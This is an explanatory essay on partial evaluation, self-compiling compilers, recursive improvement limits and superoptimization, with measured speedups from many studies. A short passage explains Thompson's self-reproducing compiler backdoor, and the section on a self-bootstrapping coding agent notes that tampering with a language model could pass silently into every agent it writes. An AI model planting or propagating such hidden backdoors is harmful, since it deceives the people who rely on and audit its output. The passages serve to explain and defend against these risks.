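Marking the interpreter keeps unnecessary code out of the compiler. For example, one line of an interpreter tests whether the current instruction is an addition, and mix can carry out this test in advance if it has the source program. An early version of mix would check whether it had a value, which works in the first projection. In the second projection, the outer mix has the text of the inner mix and the interpreter but no source program, so it can't determine the result of the inner mix's check. It has to leave the check in the compiler, with code for both outcomes,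 and do the same for every other operation in the interpreter. Sestoft and Søndergaard note that the resulting "compiler" would also have to handle the data arriving first and the source program later. If the interpreter is marked, the answer is part of its text, so the outer mix can resolve the check in advance and keep only the code that a compiler needs.

Mix needed marks to do this, but Sestoft wondered in 1985 whether they were essential, and later researchers built self-applicable specializers that decide on the fly. In 1984 people still had to mark the function calls for Mix by hand, a step that the group automated over the next two years. Interpreters also had to be written to suit the marking. Many Lisp interpreters keep a list of pairs, each holding a variable's name and its value. Only the names are known, so Mix's simple analysis would treat the whole list as unknown, and specialization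 would gain almost nothing. The remedy was to rewrite the interpreter with one list for names and another for values.

### What self-application gained

Sestoft timed Mix on an interpreter for a small imperative language and a 30-line program that computes powers. Each row of the table compares two ways of getting the same result. Times are in seconds on a VAX-11/785, a minicomputer of the period.

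| Job | Before | Time | After | Time | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the program | interp(source, d) | 6.66 | target(d) | 0.98 | 6.8 |
| Compile it | mix(interp, source) | 3.18 | compiler(source) | 0.16 | 19.9 |
| Generate the compiler | mix(mix, interp) | 68.10 | cogen(interp) | 4.26 | 16.0 |
| Generate cogen | mix(mix, mix) | 478.58 | cogen(mix) | 26.88 | 17.8 |

The times exclude the marking step and cover only specialization proper, which took 96% of Mix's running time. They include garbage collection (reclaiming memory no longer in use), which took about two thirds of the target program's 0.98 seconds. Without garbage collection, the first speedup would be about 16.

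The generated programs were longer than the originals, but not excessively so. The 30-line source program became a target program of 46 lines, and the 105-line interpreter became a compiler of 381 lines. The specialization part of Mix had 591 lines, and the compiler generator made from it had 1,736. Sestoft thought the compilers were not much larger than handwritten ones, though they contained some obviously superfluous code.

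Generating cogen took eight minutes, but it only has to be done once. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) concludes that one deep self-application can replace many shallower ones. By Sestoft's figures, cogen saves about 64 seconds per compiler, so the total time saved exceeds those eight minutes with the eighth compiler.

Speedups of 16 to 20 times are not typical of self-application. In *Compiling Actions by Partial Evaluation, Revisited*, Danvy and Rhiger (1998) timed a later specializer called Similix and found that the second projection made compiling 3.4 times as fast on average. They also tried a specializer of a different design, which self-application barely sped up. Similix works through the text of the program it specializes, much as an interpreter does, and self-application removes that overhead. The other specializer starts from a compiled program, so it has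 little such overhead. Self-application therefore helps most when the specializer is inefficient. The other specializer was also about 28 times as fast as the compiler that Similix had generated by self-application.

### Reaching the same generator in steps

With Futamura's method, there is no compiler generator at all until the specializer can process itself. Robert Glück of the University of Copenhagen worked out the theory of a more gradual route in 2009 and later tested it, as Glück (2012), in *Bootstrapping Compiler Generators from Partial Evaluators*, reports. It needs an existing compiler generator, here called cog, which someone may have written by hand, and a new specializer mix:

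```
cog1 = cog(mix)
cog2 = cog1(mix)
cog3 = cog2(mix)
```

All three results are working compiler generators, and the old generator's influence on them fades step by step. The compilers that cog1 makes already produce the target programs that mix would produce, but the compilers' own text still reflects the methods of cog. The compilers that cog2 makes have the same text as those from the second projection, and only the text of cog2 itself is still in the old style. With cog3 that is gone too, since

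```
cog3 = cog2(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = cogen
```

A fourth step returns cog3 again. The specializer determines this fixed point, so two correct generators of very different quality would lead to the same final text, though the better one would get there sooner.

Glück's experiments supported this. Starting from two different generators, he reproduced the compiler generator of a 1991 specializer exactly, in 94 and 82 milliseconds, compared with 171 for the third projection. The compiler generator could then reproduce itself in 33 milliseconds. Stopping after two steps barely reduced speed, although the generator could be up to twice as large. Stopping after one step has the advantage that the specializer never needs to be able to process itself.

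### Why the factors do not multiply

Each of the three projections makes something faster, but the gains do not necessarily multiply. *Programs as Diagrams* (Pavlovic, 2022), a textbook on the theory of computation, does multiply them, saying that if each projection gives a speedup of 10, applying all three gives a speedup of 1,000.

Suppose an interpreter takes 1,000 seconds to run a program, and the first projection cuts this to 100. The second projection then cuts the time to compile the program from, say, 50 seconds to 5, and the third cuts the time to generate the compiler from 800 seconds to 80. Each gain is a factor of 10, but the program still takes 100 seconds. A speedup of 1,000 would require it to finish in one second, and the second and third projections don't change the target program at all. Pavlovic is more careful in the preceding sentence, writing that each step improves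 the execution of "some programs", though these are different programs at each step.

Sestoft's first three speedups multiply to about 2,200. His measurements can also be used to check whether the whole job, including compilation, gets much faster. The table shows the total time in seconds for three kinds of work, including the time to build the tools each method needs. It assumes that the times he measured hold for every language and program.

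| Work | Interpret | Specialize the interpreter for each program | Generate each compiler with mix | Build cogen first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One program, run 1,000 times | 6,660 | 983 | 1,048 | 1,463 |
| 1,000 programs in one language, each run once | 6,660 | 4,160 | 1,208 | 1,623 |
| 1,000 languages, one program in each, run once | 6,660 | 4,160 | 69,240 | 5,879 |

The best speedup over plain interpretation is 6.8 in the first row, 5.5 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Building cogen is never the fastest choice here. In the third row, it cuts the total from 69,240 seconds to 5,879 if every language must have a compiler, but for a single run of a single program it is quicker not to make a compiler. Even if compiling took no time, each run would still take 0.98 seconds, so the speedup over interpretation can't exceed 6.8, which is the kind of limit Amdahl's law describes.

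Slowdowns multiply when interpreters are stacked. If one interpreter runs a second, which runs a third, which runs a program, and each layer makes everything above it ten times slower, the program runs 1,000 times slower than it would alone. Specializing away all three layers would make it 1,000 times faster, but that only restores the speed it would have had without the interpreters.

### Removing one layer of interpretation

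Jones proposed a test of whether a specializer removes a whole layer. It uses a self-interpreter, which is an interpreter written in the language it interprets. Specializing a self-interpreter to a program p gives a residual program in the same language as p, so the two running times can be compared directly. A specializer is Jones-optimal if, for a natural self-interpreter sint and every program p and input d,

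```
target = mix(sint, p)
time of target on d  ≤  time of p on d
```

If p takes 2 seconds alone and 20 seconds under the self-interpreter, the residual program must take at most 2 seconds to pass the test. The useless specializer that only attaches the source program to the interpreter fails, because its output still takes 20 seconds. Jones reports that a specializer has been proved to pass for a simple language like Scheme, a dialect of Lisp.

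The standard of comparison is p itself, even if p is inefficient. If p sorts a list in n² steps, a Jones-optimal specializer may return a program that also takes n² steps. "Optimal" means only that none of the interpreter's overhead is left. When Sestoft used Mix to specialize a natural self-interpreter to a program, he got the original program back with only its function names changed. The interpreter had disappeared completely, but the program was no faster than before. He had also considered requiring the fastest possible residual program, but concluded that this seemed to make specialization uncomputable.

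Jones-optimality is hard to combine with self-application and a guarantee that the output is well formed. Brown and Palsberg (2018), in *Jones-Optimal Partial Evaluation by Specialization-Safe Normalization*, describe the first specializer that has all three. Its type guarantees that it always generates type-correct code. It simplifies programs by replacing function calls with function bodies. Copying an unfinished computation into two places can double the work, so an analysis of which variables a program uses at most once guides the specializer towards replacements that reduce the running time. Brown and Palsberg proved that it is Jones-optimal under call-by-value. In experiments with three self-interpreters, it also passed the test for Jones-optimality under two other ways of evaluating arguments. Testing several interpreters is a useful precaution, because a specializer could pass with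 one only because of a peculiarity in how that interpreter was written.

### Specializing the output again

One can also run a specializer on its own output instead of on itself. The speedups from these passes do multiply, because they all apply to the same program.

Anders Bondorf and Jens Palsberg tried this in the 1990s, when they used Similix to compile action notation, a language for describing what programs in other languages do. A second pass over one of their residual programs made the program twice as fast, but the pass took ten times as long as the whole original compilation. Danvy and Rhiger repeated the experiment with four programs, one in a small language called HypoPL and three in a subset of Ada. The last column below is the number of runs after which the second pass has saved more time than it took.

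| Program | After one pass | After two | Speedup | Time for second pass | Runs to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bubble sort (HypoPL) | 51 ms | 15 ms | 3.4 | 1.6 s | about 40 |
| Bubble sort (Ada) | 224 ms | 115 ms | 1.9 | 182 s | about 1,700 |
| Prime sieve (Ada) | 150 ms | 90 ms | 1.7 | 46 s | about 760 |
| Euclid's algorithm (Ada) | 50 ms | 10 ms | 5.0 | 0.7 s | about 20 |

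The average speedup was 3.0. The HypoPL bubble sort had taken 8.3 seconds in the interpreter, so the two passes together made it about 550 times as fast.

A third pass brought the programs to an essentially stable form, so the gains did not compound. Later passes made trivial changes, such as reordering parameters. Sometimes each extra pass unfolded one more iteration of a loop, which changed the text without making the program faster. Someone also had to add an annotation by hand before each pass, or the specializer might not have stopped.

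Danvy and Rhiger conclude that Similix's marking step was too conservative. The first pass classed some known values as unknown, and the second recovered part of what the first had missed. Their other specializer supports this reading. Its output did not change on a second pass, and in its better configuration that output ran nearly as fast as Similix's did after two. The extra factor of 2 or 3 therefore came from making up for a shortfall in the first pass, and the gains stopped once that was done. Even if every pass gave a linear speedup, any fixed number of them would multiply to another linear speedup, so ten passes would not change the growth rate of a program's running time.

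### Systems that use the first projection today

The first projection is now in industrial use, because many programming languages start with only an interpreter. Developers usually then write a just-in-time compiler, which translates parts of a program into machine code while it runs. This compiler is a second definition of the language, and subtle differences between it and the interpreter regularly cause security holes in web browsers. *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation* (Fallin and Bernstein, 2024) presents weval, a tool that derives compiled code from the interpreter instead.

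The main obstacle is the interpreter's central loop, which handles one instruction per iteration. A standard compiler analysis can replace a variable with its value only if that value never changes. The variable that holds the current position in the program changes at every iteration, so the analysis treats it as unknown and leaves the interpreter as it was. With weval, the interpreter's author adds a short annotation to the loop, and weval analyzes the loop separately for each position, producing separate code for each instruction of the source program. As with Mix, a person specifies where to specialize, and a bad annotation can make the generated code slower but not incorrect.

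The resulting code was 2.17 times as fast on average for SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox, and 1.84 times as fast for the standard Lua interpreter. The Lua version took three hours to write and added 173 lines to the interpreter's source. These speedups are well below Mix's 6.8. One reason is that weval works before the program runs, when the types of the program's values aren't yet known. An addition in JavaScript may involve whole numbers, fractions or text, so the output still contains the code that checks for each type.

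Other systems specialize while the program runs and can use such information. GraalVM does this through its Truffle framework for languages including Ruby and JavaScript, but the interpreter has to be written specially for Truffle, and programs take a long time to reach full speed. PyPy, a fast implementation of Python, records what the interpreter does in loops that run often and compiles the recording. Its interpreter has to be written in a restricted form of Python.

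Researchers also use the first projection to build program analyzers. An abstract interpreter runs a program on descriptions of values, such as "some positive number", to find out what could happen on any input. *Retargeting an Abstract Interpreter for a New Language by Partial Evaluation* (2025) starts with an abstract interpreter for one language and an ordinary interpreter, written in that language, for a new language. The abstract interpreter can analyze a program in the new language by analyzing the ordinary interpreter as it runs that program, but the extra layer of interpretation makes this slow. Specializing the abstract interpreter to the ordinary one removes that layer and leaves an abstract interpreter for the new language.

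For weval, the second projection would turn an interpreter into a standalone compiler that doesn't contain the specializer. This would be most useful in a just-in-time compiler, where the user waits while the specializer runs. Fallin and Bernstein call it an interesting goal but "out of reach today".

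## Compilers that compile themselves

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so that it can translate its own source code. For example, the default build process for GCC, the GNU project's compiler for C and other languages, uses GCC to compile itself. This is called bootstrapping.

### The three-stage bootstrap

Suppose programmers have written the source code S of a new compiler, which optimizes better than the one already on their machine. They build it in three steps:

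```
stage1 = old(S)
stage2 = stage1(S)
stage3 = stage2(S)
```

All three stages are machine-code versions of S, so they all apply the new optimizations to the programs they compile. But stage 1 runs slowly, because the old compiler produced its machine code. Stage 2 is the first version that both applies the new optimizations and benefits from them. If they make a compiler run twice as fast, the times might be:

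| Compiler | Built by | Time to compile S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 | old compiler | 100 seconds |
| Stage 2 | stage 1 | 50 seconds |
| Stage 3 | stage 2 | 50 seconds |

A fourth stage would also take 50 seconds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has used such a compiler as an example in arguments about self-improvement.

Stages 2 and 3 are in fact the same program, byte for byte, under two conditions. The compiler must be deterministic, meaning that its output depends only on the program it compiles, and not on the time of day or on how fast the compiler runs. Each translation of S must also be correct, meaning that the resulting machine code computes the function that S describes. Call this function F. It takes source code as input and gives machine code as output. The proof has four steps:

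1. The old compiler translates S correctly, so stage 1 computes F.
2. Stage 2 is what stage 1 outputs when given S, so stage 2 is F(S).
3. Stage 1 translates S correctly, so stage 2 also computes F.
4. Stage 3 is what stage 2 outputs when given S, so stage 3 is F(S) too.

By the same reasoning, every later stage is F(S), much as the compiler generator cogen reproduces its own text. The compiler therefore stops changing after stage 2, however good its optimizations are. This holds for any old compiler that translates S correctly.

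### Using the fixed point as a test

If stages 2 and 3 differ, at least one of the conditions has failed. GCC's developers use this to find bugs. The standard build runs all three stages, and GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes a command that compares the last two, on the grounds that a compiler's output should not depend on how the compiler was built.

For example, a new optimization might mistranslate a loop in GCC's own source. Stage 1 would then produce a faulty stage 2, which might generate different instructions when it compiled the same source again. According to GCC's installation guide, a mismatch between stages 2 and 3 normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is potentially a serious bug. On most systems the build also checks that requesting debugging information doesn't change the instructions. It includes debugging information only in stage 3, then strips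 it out before comparing the stages. On a few systems the files always differ for other reasons, and the person building GCC has to turn the comparison off.

A match does not prove that the compiler is correct. If it mistranslates some construct that its own source never uses, stages 2 and 3 will still be identical.

A match doesn't rule out sabotage either, as Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Chlipala (2026) describes the attack in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*. An attacker changes a compiler's source so that the compiler inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, such as a password checker. A second change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the result, and restores the original source. The installed compiler then puts the sabotage back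 every time it compiles the clean source. That source now has two fixed points, a correct compiler and a sabotaged one, each of which reproduces itself exactly. The proof doesn't apply to the sabotaged one because its first step requires the old compiler to have translated S correctly, which it did not.

### Gains from optimizations and profiles

The speedup from stage 1 to stage 2 depends on how poorly the old compiler optimized. In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) timed a set of standard programs, including GCC, with and without a manufacturer's optimizations. GCC ran 2.8 times as fast with them. A compiler could gain roughly that much if the old compiler did not optimize at all.

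The old compiler is usually just last year's version, so there is much less to gain. The Rust compiler relies on LLVM, a library of compiler components that the C and C++ compiler Clang also uses. *Speeding up the Rust compiler without changing its code* (2022) reports that building LLVM with version 14 of its own tools instead of version 13 hardly made the Rust compiler faster, although it reduced the compiler's peak memory use by 4.75% on average.

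Developers get larger gains from profile-guided optimization, which uses a record of what the compiler does while it runs. In GCC's version, stage 1 first builds a compiler with counters added to its code. That compiler then compiles GCC as a training run, and the counters record how often it executes each instruction and which way each branch goes. The final build uses these counts.

The counts contain information that is missing from the source code. A compiler tests for many errors and unusual cases, and how often these occur depends on the programs people compile. With a profile, the optimizer can place instructions that usually run together next to each other in memory and move the rare ones elsewhere. In the terms of the proof, the profile is an additional input, so a new profile can lead to a new fixed point.

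GCC's guide gives a speedup of about 7%, measured on a version from the early 2000s. LLVM's build guide mentions users who cut compile times by 20%, and Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries* reports builds about 22% faster on Windows. Woerister's *Exploring PGO for the Rust compiler* (2020) found that the Rust compiler executed only about 5% fewer instructions but took 10 to 16% less time. He suggests that more of the needed code fit in the processor's small, fast instruction memory.

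Amdahl's law also limited Woerister's gains. When the Rust compiler builds an optimized version of a large graphics program, it spends more than 80% of its time in LLVM, so a 5% saving on the rest shortens the whole job by only 1%. He had to profile LLVM and the rest of the compiler separately to speed up both. Profiling also nearly tripled the time it took to build the compiler.

Profiling the optimized compiler again in the same way should gain almost nothing. The counts depend on the compiler's source and the training programs, and rearranging the machine code changes neither. The same training programs would therefore produce the same counts, and a deterministic build would return the same compiler. Different training programs could change the result, but LLVM's guide warns that profiles help only when they resemble the intended use. For instance, a profile of a compiler generating code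 for Intel-type processors is not much help to a user who needs code for ARM processors.

A second round does help if it measures something new. *BOLT* (Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool from Facebook that profiles the finished machine code and rearranges it. Suppose the compiler copies a small function containing a test into two places, and the test always succeeds in one and always fails in the other. A profile that refers back to the source records that the test succeeds half the time, which doesn't help the compiler choose an arrangement. A profile of the machine code has separate counts for the two copies, so the tool can arrange each for its usual case.

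BOLT made GCC and Clang up to 20.4% faster even after they had been built with profile-guided and whole-program optimization. Without those earlier optimizations, the gain was up to 52.1%. The second profile therefore recovers information that the first one lost, much as a second specialization pass recovers what a conservative first pass missed.

### Proebsting's law

Each bootstrap soon reaches its fixed point, but programmers keep adding optimizations to the source. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated that these improvements double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. He was parodying Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. He assumed that optimized programs run about four times as fast as unoptimized ones, which is two doublings, and that optimization research had been going on for 36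 years. According to Scott, Proebsting picked the two numbers to make the answer 18.

Scott tested the assumed factor of four. Optimization made eight programs that mostly handle whole numbers run 3.3 times as fast on average, and nine scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. These gains work out to about 2.8% and 4.9% a year over the 45 years since research began in 1955. Better hardware was adding about 60% a year at the time.

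Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, object that this is the wrong comparison because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. In Scott's experiment, even with optimization turned off, the compiler he used for the whole-number programs improved short sequences of instructions and chose the more efficient instructions, so his figures for those programs probably leave out some of the progress since 1955. Lopes and Regehr still think that 4% a year is likely too high. They would prefer to run old and new compilers on the same programs and the same machine, which is hard over decades because few platforms last that long.

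A 2022 blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, *On Proebsting's Law*, tries this for a ten-year span, comparing the 2010 and 2020 versions of LLVM on a library for processing 3D models. Code compiled with the newer version was usually 10 to 20% faster, and in a few cases up to 5% slower. At that rate, speed would double about every 50 years. The author warns that this was an evening's work on one library, which programmers had already tuned by hand, leaving the compiler less to improve.

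The compilers themselves became slower. At a standard optimization level, the older LLVM compiled the library in 0.62 seconds and the newer one in 1.35. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) found a similar trade-off in GCC, where compile times rose by about 42% in nine years while the output got faster at the higher optimization levels. The extra work of optimizing slowed these compilers more than their own improved optimizations sped them up.

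The feedback in this loop is weak. A better compiler produces a faster compiler, but a person still has to think of the next optimization, and halving compile times doesn't halve the time that takes.

### What moves the fixed point

The proof assumes that S stays the same. If programmers add an optimization, the compiler moves to a new fixed point, which may not be faster. Suppose a compiler takes 50 seconds to compile itself. A new optimization makes compiled programs run 10% faster, but applying it adds 5 seconds of work. The new stage 1 takes 55 seconds. Stage 2 runs 10% faster, so it takes 50 seconds. The new compiler takes as long to compile itself as the old one did, although every other program it compiles runs 10% faster.

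Searching longer can also improve the output. Lopes and Regehr point out that a compiler would ideally keep transforming a program until no obviously useful transformation was left, but there is rarely enough time. *Collective Mind, Part II* (2015) used an eight-year-old version of GCC to compile one program with at least 100 combinations of optimization settings, and test-ran each result. The best combination improved the running time by 27% compared with GCC's highest standard setting, but made the program file 34% larger. The best settings for one class of input images could also make the program much slower on another.

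The proof also doesn't cover a compiler that searches until a time limit runs out, because its output depends on its own speed. Stage 2 runs faster than stage 1 and can search more in the same time, so stage 3 may be better than stage 2.

### A compiler that evolved an optimization

The source can also change without a programmer editing it. In *Evolution of Tail-Call Optimization in a Population of Self-Hosting Compilers*, Williams (2013) bred small compilers that reproduce by compiling their own source code. Random mutations altered the source, so offspring could compile programs differently from their parent.

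The optimization that evolved removes an unnecessary step from some function calls. Before a function calls another, it normally saves its place so that it can continue afterwards. If the call is the last thing the function does, it has nothing left to continue, so saving its place wastes time. The original compiler generated code to save and restore the place for every call. It could avoid this for last calls by adding a check to two parts of its source, one for calls with one argument and one for calls with two. Williams measured how much work self-compilation took by counting how often the compiler restored its place.

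| Checks present | Restores per self-compilation |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 551 |
| First only | 333 |
| Second only | 432 |
| Both | 183 |

Each check takes two mutations, and the first makes the compiler slower. The first mutation replaces a piece of code with a test whose two branches both contain that code, so the compiler still works but has more source to compile. A second mutation can then simplify one of the branches, which produces a useful check if the test happens to be the right one. Selection for efficiency alone would tend to eliminate the intermediate form before the second mutation occurred, so Williams alternated ten generations of selection for complexity with ten of selection for efficiency.

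He started each run with 200 copies of the original compiler. Both checks evolved within 100 generations in 81 of 100 runs, and in half of those runs they did so within 29. In about a third of the successful runs, the two checks arose in separate lines of descent and came together when two compilers exchanged parts of their source. A mutant survived only if its offspring and its offspring's offspring contained the same number of instructions. This test resembles GCC's comparison of stages 2 and 3 but takes less computation.

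The savings show a small sign of compounding. Separately, the checks save 218 and 119 restores, 337 in total, but together they save 368, presumably because each check also reduces the work of compiling the other's source code. The gain is still only a factor of three, and Williams reports no further optimization after these two. The rules for mutation and selection stayed outside the evolving programs, so a better compiler was no better at finding the next improvement. As future work, Williams suggests moving the mutation rules into the programs.

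### A coding agent that wrote itself again

In 2026 an AI system went through a similar sequence. A coding agent is a program that takes a task in ordinary language and carries it out by repeatedly calling a language model, which writes the code and decides which tools to use. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, started with a 926-word specification of such an agent, which a language model had written. He gave it to Claude Code, an existing agent from Anthropic, with a one-line request to implement it in a single Python file. The result worked without any manual changes. He then gave the new agent the same specification and the same request:

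```
agent0 = ClaudeCode(specification)
agent1 = agent0(specification)
```

Monperrus checked both programs against the specification by hand and found that they satisfied it. He describes the agent as a fixed point, like a compiler that compiles itself. But this fixed point is much weaker than GCC's, because stages 2 and 3 of GCC have to match byte for byte, while the two agents only have to meet the same short specification. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a web version of the article, Monperrus writes that the sequence "converges immediately" if agents count as equivalent when they pass the same tests. By that standard, a slow and clumsy agent is equivalent to an excellent one if both meet the specification.

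The experiment therefore shows that an agent can reproduce itself, but not whether it can improve itself. Monperrus reports no running times, no comparison of the two agents on other tasks, and no third generation. Each agent is a thin layer of code that relies on a language model for most of its ability, and the experiment did not change that model. Monperrus notes that the bootstrap fails with earlier or smaller models, whose programs either don't run or don't meet the specification.

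He concludes that improving the agent means improving its specification, since anyone can regenerate the code. He also sees a risk like the one Thompson described. If someone tampers with the language model, the tampering can pass into every agent it writes, even though the specification looks clean.

### Proofs that carry over to every stage

GCC's comparison can reveal a faulty compiler but cannot prove that a compiler is correct. A verified compiler has a computer-checked proof that every program it compiles behaves as its source code specifies. Chlipala points out that this theorem also applies when the compiler compiles itself. The compiler's source has been proved correct, and the compiled version behaves the same way, so it is also a correct compiler. It can then compile the source again with the same guarantee, so by induction the compiler remains correct after any number of rounds.

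Few verified compilers can compile themselves. The best known, CompCert, compiles C but is written in the language of the proof system Rocq, so it can't compile its own source. CakeML is Chlipala's main example of a verified compiler that does compile itself.

The theorem guarantees what each new compiler computes but not how long it takes, so a compiler can still become slower. The theorem can also miss some security problems for the same reason. Chlipala gives the example of an email server that always returns the right messages but whose response time depends on what is in someone else's inbox, which leaks information. As a research challenge, he proposes a verified compiler that compiles itself, searches many alternative programs in parallel, and also meets requirements of this kind. He reports no measurements of speed.

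If programmers change the source to add an optimization, they need a new proof, which used to take experts a great deal of work. AI systems have greatly reduced that work. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten AI agents built a small programming language over a weekend, with five optimizations that they proved correct in the proof system Lean. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler for which Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs. Because a computer checks the proofs, people can know that the verified code is correct without reading it.

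Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, a verified compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. AI models, mainly GPT-5.6, did the work, and no human read or wrote any of the code. People still had to steer the project, but Paradigm expected agents to be able to manage such a task by themselves, probably by the end of 2026.

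## Searching for the fastest code: superoptimization

An ordinary compiler improves a program by applying prewritten rules, so it misses any improvement the rules don't cover. A superoptimizer instead searches for the fastest sequence of machine instructions that computes the same function as a given sequence. *Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema et al., 2017) traces the idea to a 1979 paper by C. W. Fraser. The name "superoptimizer" comes from a program that Henry Massalin wrote in the 1980s.

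Most superoptimizers handle only short instruction sequences without loops. Such a sequence always finishes and works on registers of fixed size, so a checker can in principle decide exactly whether a replacement computes the same function, which no checker can do for every pair of programs. Superoptimizing loop-free pieces gives at most a linear speedup, because a replacement saves only a bounded number of instructions each time it runs, and the program still repeats its loops as many times as before.

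### Trying every sequence

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that tries each instruction on its own, then every sequence of two, then of three, and so on, until one gives the same results as the original code. It looks for the shortest sequence, which is usually also a fast one.

Massalin's main example is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler for the Motorola 68020 processor turned it into nine instructions. Massalin estimated that most programmers would need eight and clever ones six, using comparisons and jumps. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no jumps. It relies on the carry flag, a bit that arithmetic instructions set when a result doesn't fit in the register. x starts in register d0 and the answer ends up in d1.

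| Instruction | Effect | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| add d0, d0 | doubles x, which moves its sign into the carry | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 0 |
| subx d1, d1 | sets d1 to minus the carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 |
| negx d0 | sets the carry unless x is 0 | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| addx d1, d1 | doubles d1 and adds the carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The first version of the superoptimizer checked equivalence exactly, by turning the candidate and the original program into logical formulas and comparing them. It checked about 40 candidates a second, enough to search sequences of up to three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on test inputs instead. For the sign function it began with −1000, 0 and 456, since most wrong programs fail on one of those, and then tried every number from −1024 to 1024. This raised the rate to 50,000 candidates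 a second, and the longest programs it generated had 12 instructions and took several hours to find. Massalin inspected the programs that passed by hand and never found an incorrect one.

The number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With b possible instructions, there are bⁿ sequences of length n. *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (Bansal and Aiken, 2006) counts them for the x86 processors used in most PCs. The paper's program skips sequences that differ from others only in the names of registers and constants, and single instructions that have a faster equivalent. The last column uses the program's speed of 500,000 sequences a second, and the last row assumes that growth continues at the same rate.

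| Length | All sequences | Sequences left to try | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,453 | 644 | about a millisecond |
| 2 | 29 million | 1.2 million | 2.4 seconds |
| 3 | 162 billion | 3.1 billion | 1.7 hours |
| 4 | about 880 trillion | about 8 trillion | about 6 months |

Length 4 is feasible with a few hundred machines. Length 5 would take one machine about 1,300 years.

### Learned replacement rules

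Bansal and Aiken's solution was to search once and keep the results. Their program first collects the short instruction sequences that occur in existing software. It then runs every candidate sequence of up to three instructions on two random machine states. If a candidate leaves the machine in the same state as one of the collected sequences, the program runs a longer test on the pair and then an exact check with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Many pairs passed the tests but failed the exact check. Each confirmed improvement becomes a replacement rule.

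The optimizer kept applying its roughly 2,100 rules for improving speed until none matched, and it could process a whole program in under two seconds. On six small array-processing routines, its code ran 1.7 to 10 times as fast as GCC's optimized code, partly because the rules introduced instructions that process several numbers at once, which GCC rarely used. On full applications, its code was only 1 to 5% faster than GCC's and less than 1% faster than that of Intel's compiler.

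One example is a loop that doubles every number in a linked list. A chain of rules shortened the unoptimized code from nine instructions to five. A standard compiler produces only three, because it keeps the current position in a register between iterations. No rule that covers only a few neighbouring instructions can justify that change.

### Random search

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on trying everything. Their superoptimizer, STOKE, keeps one current program of up to 50 instructions and proposes random changes to it, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one. It gives each program a score:

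cost = wrong output bits on test inputs + estimated running time

STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost, and it accepts one that raises the cost by c with probability e^(−0.1c). For example, it accepts an increase of 10 about 37% of the time. Accepting some bad changes helps it escape from programs that no single change improves.

STOKE can run nearly 500,000 tests a second, but fewer than 100 exact checks, which is far too slow for checking every candidate. It therefore sends a candidate to the exact checker only if it passes every test. If the checker finds an input on which the candidate and the original program differ, STOKE adds that input to the tests.

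The best-known result is STOKE's version of a piece of multiplication code from OpenSSL, an encryption library. It has 11 instructions, runs 1.6 times as fast as GCC's most optimized code, and is slightly faster than experts' handwritten assembly. GCC splits a large multiplication into four smaller ones, while STOKE found an instruction that does it all at once. Small changes to the original code almost never lead to this method, because STOKE would have to build it alongside the old one, slowing the program down, before it could delete the old one. So STOKE also runs a search that starts from random instructions and ignores speed until the program is correct. Each search had 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 machines.

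Random search depends on partly correct programs scoring better than useless ones. This fails for a function that rounds a number up to the next power of two. The right answer has a single 1 among its bits, so a program that always returns 0 gets only one bit wrong and scores almost as well as a correct program. The search from random instructions failed on this problem and two others in a set of 25 bit-manipulation problems. STOKE also did worse than GCC on the linked-list loop, for the same reason as Bansal and Aiken's rules.

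### Using a solver to find the program

A solver can also do the searching. Joshi, Nelson and Randall (2001) started building a code generator for inner loops and critical subroutines around an automatic theorem prover. *Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) describes the purest form of this approach, in which the prover receives a claim such as "no program computes this function within eight cycles". If the claim is false, the counterexample is a program that does.

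Such queries are very hard to answer, so later tools split them into smaller ones. Souper, which works on LLVM's intermediate code, first looks for a replacement that needs no new instructions, then for one that needs a single new instruction, and so on. At each size, the solver finds a way to connect the instructions that gives the right answer on a sample input, then checks whether it is right on all inputs. If it isn't, Souper rules out that arrangement and tries again.

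Compiler developers have used Souper mainly as a source of ideas. Microsoft's team added 40 of Souper's optimizations to their C++ compiler by hand, which made Windows about 0.02% smaller. When Souper ran automatically inside LLVM, restricted to replacing calculations with constants, it made five of twelve standard benchmark programs faster and seven slower.

Minotaur focuses on instructions that process several numbers at once. It lists combinations of instructions, and the solver fills in the constants. In one loop from the compression program gzip, LLVM's code reversed a block of 32 characters, compared each with a full stop, and reversed the results. Minotaur removed both unnecessary reversals, cutting the processor's internal operations from 13 to 3. On an Intel processor, the average gain over LLVM was 7.3% for a library that calculates with very large numbers and 1.5% for SPEC CPU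 2017, a standard set of applications.

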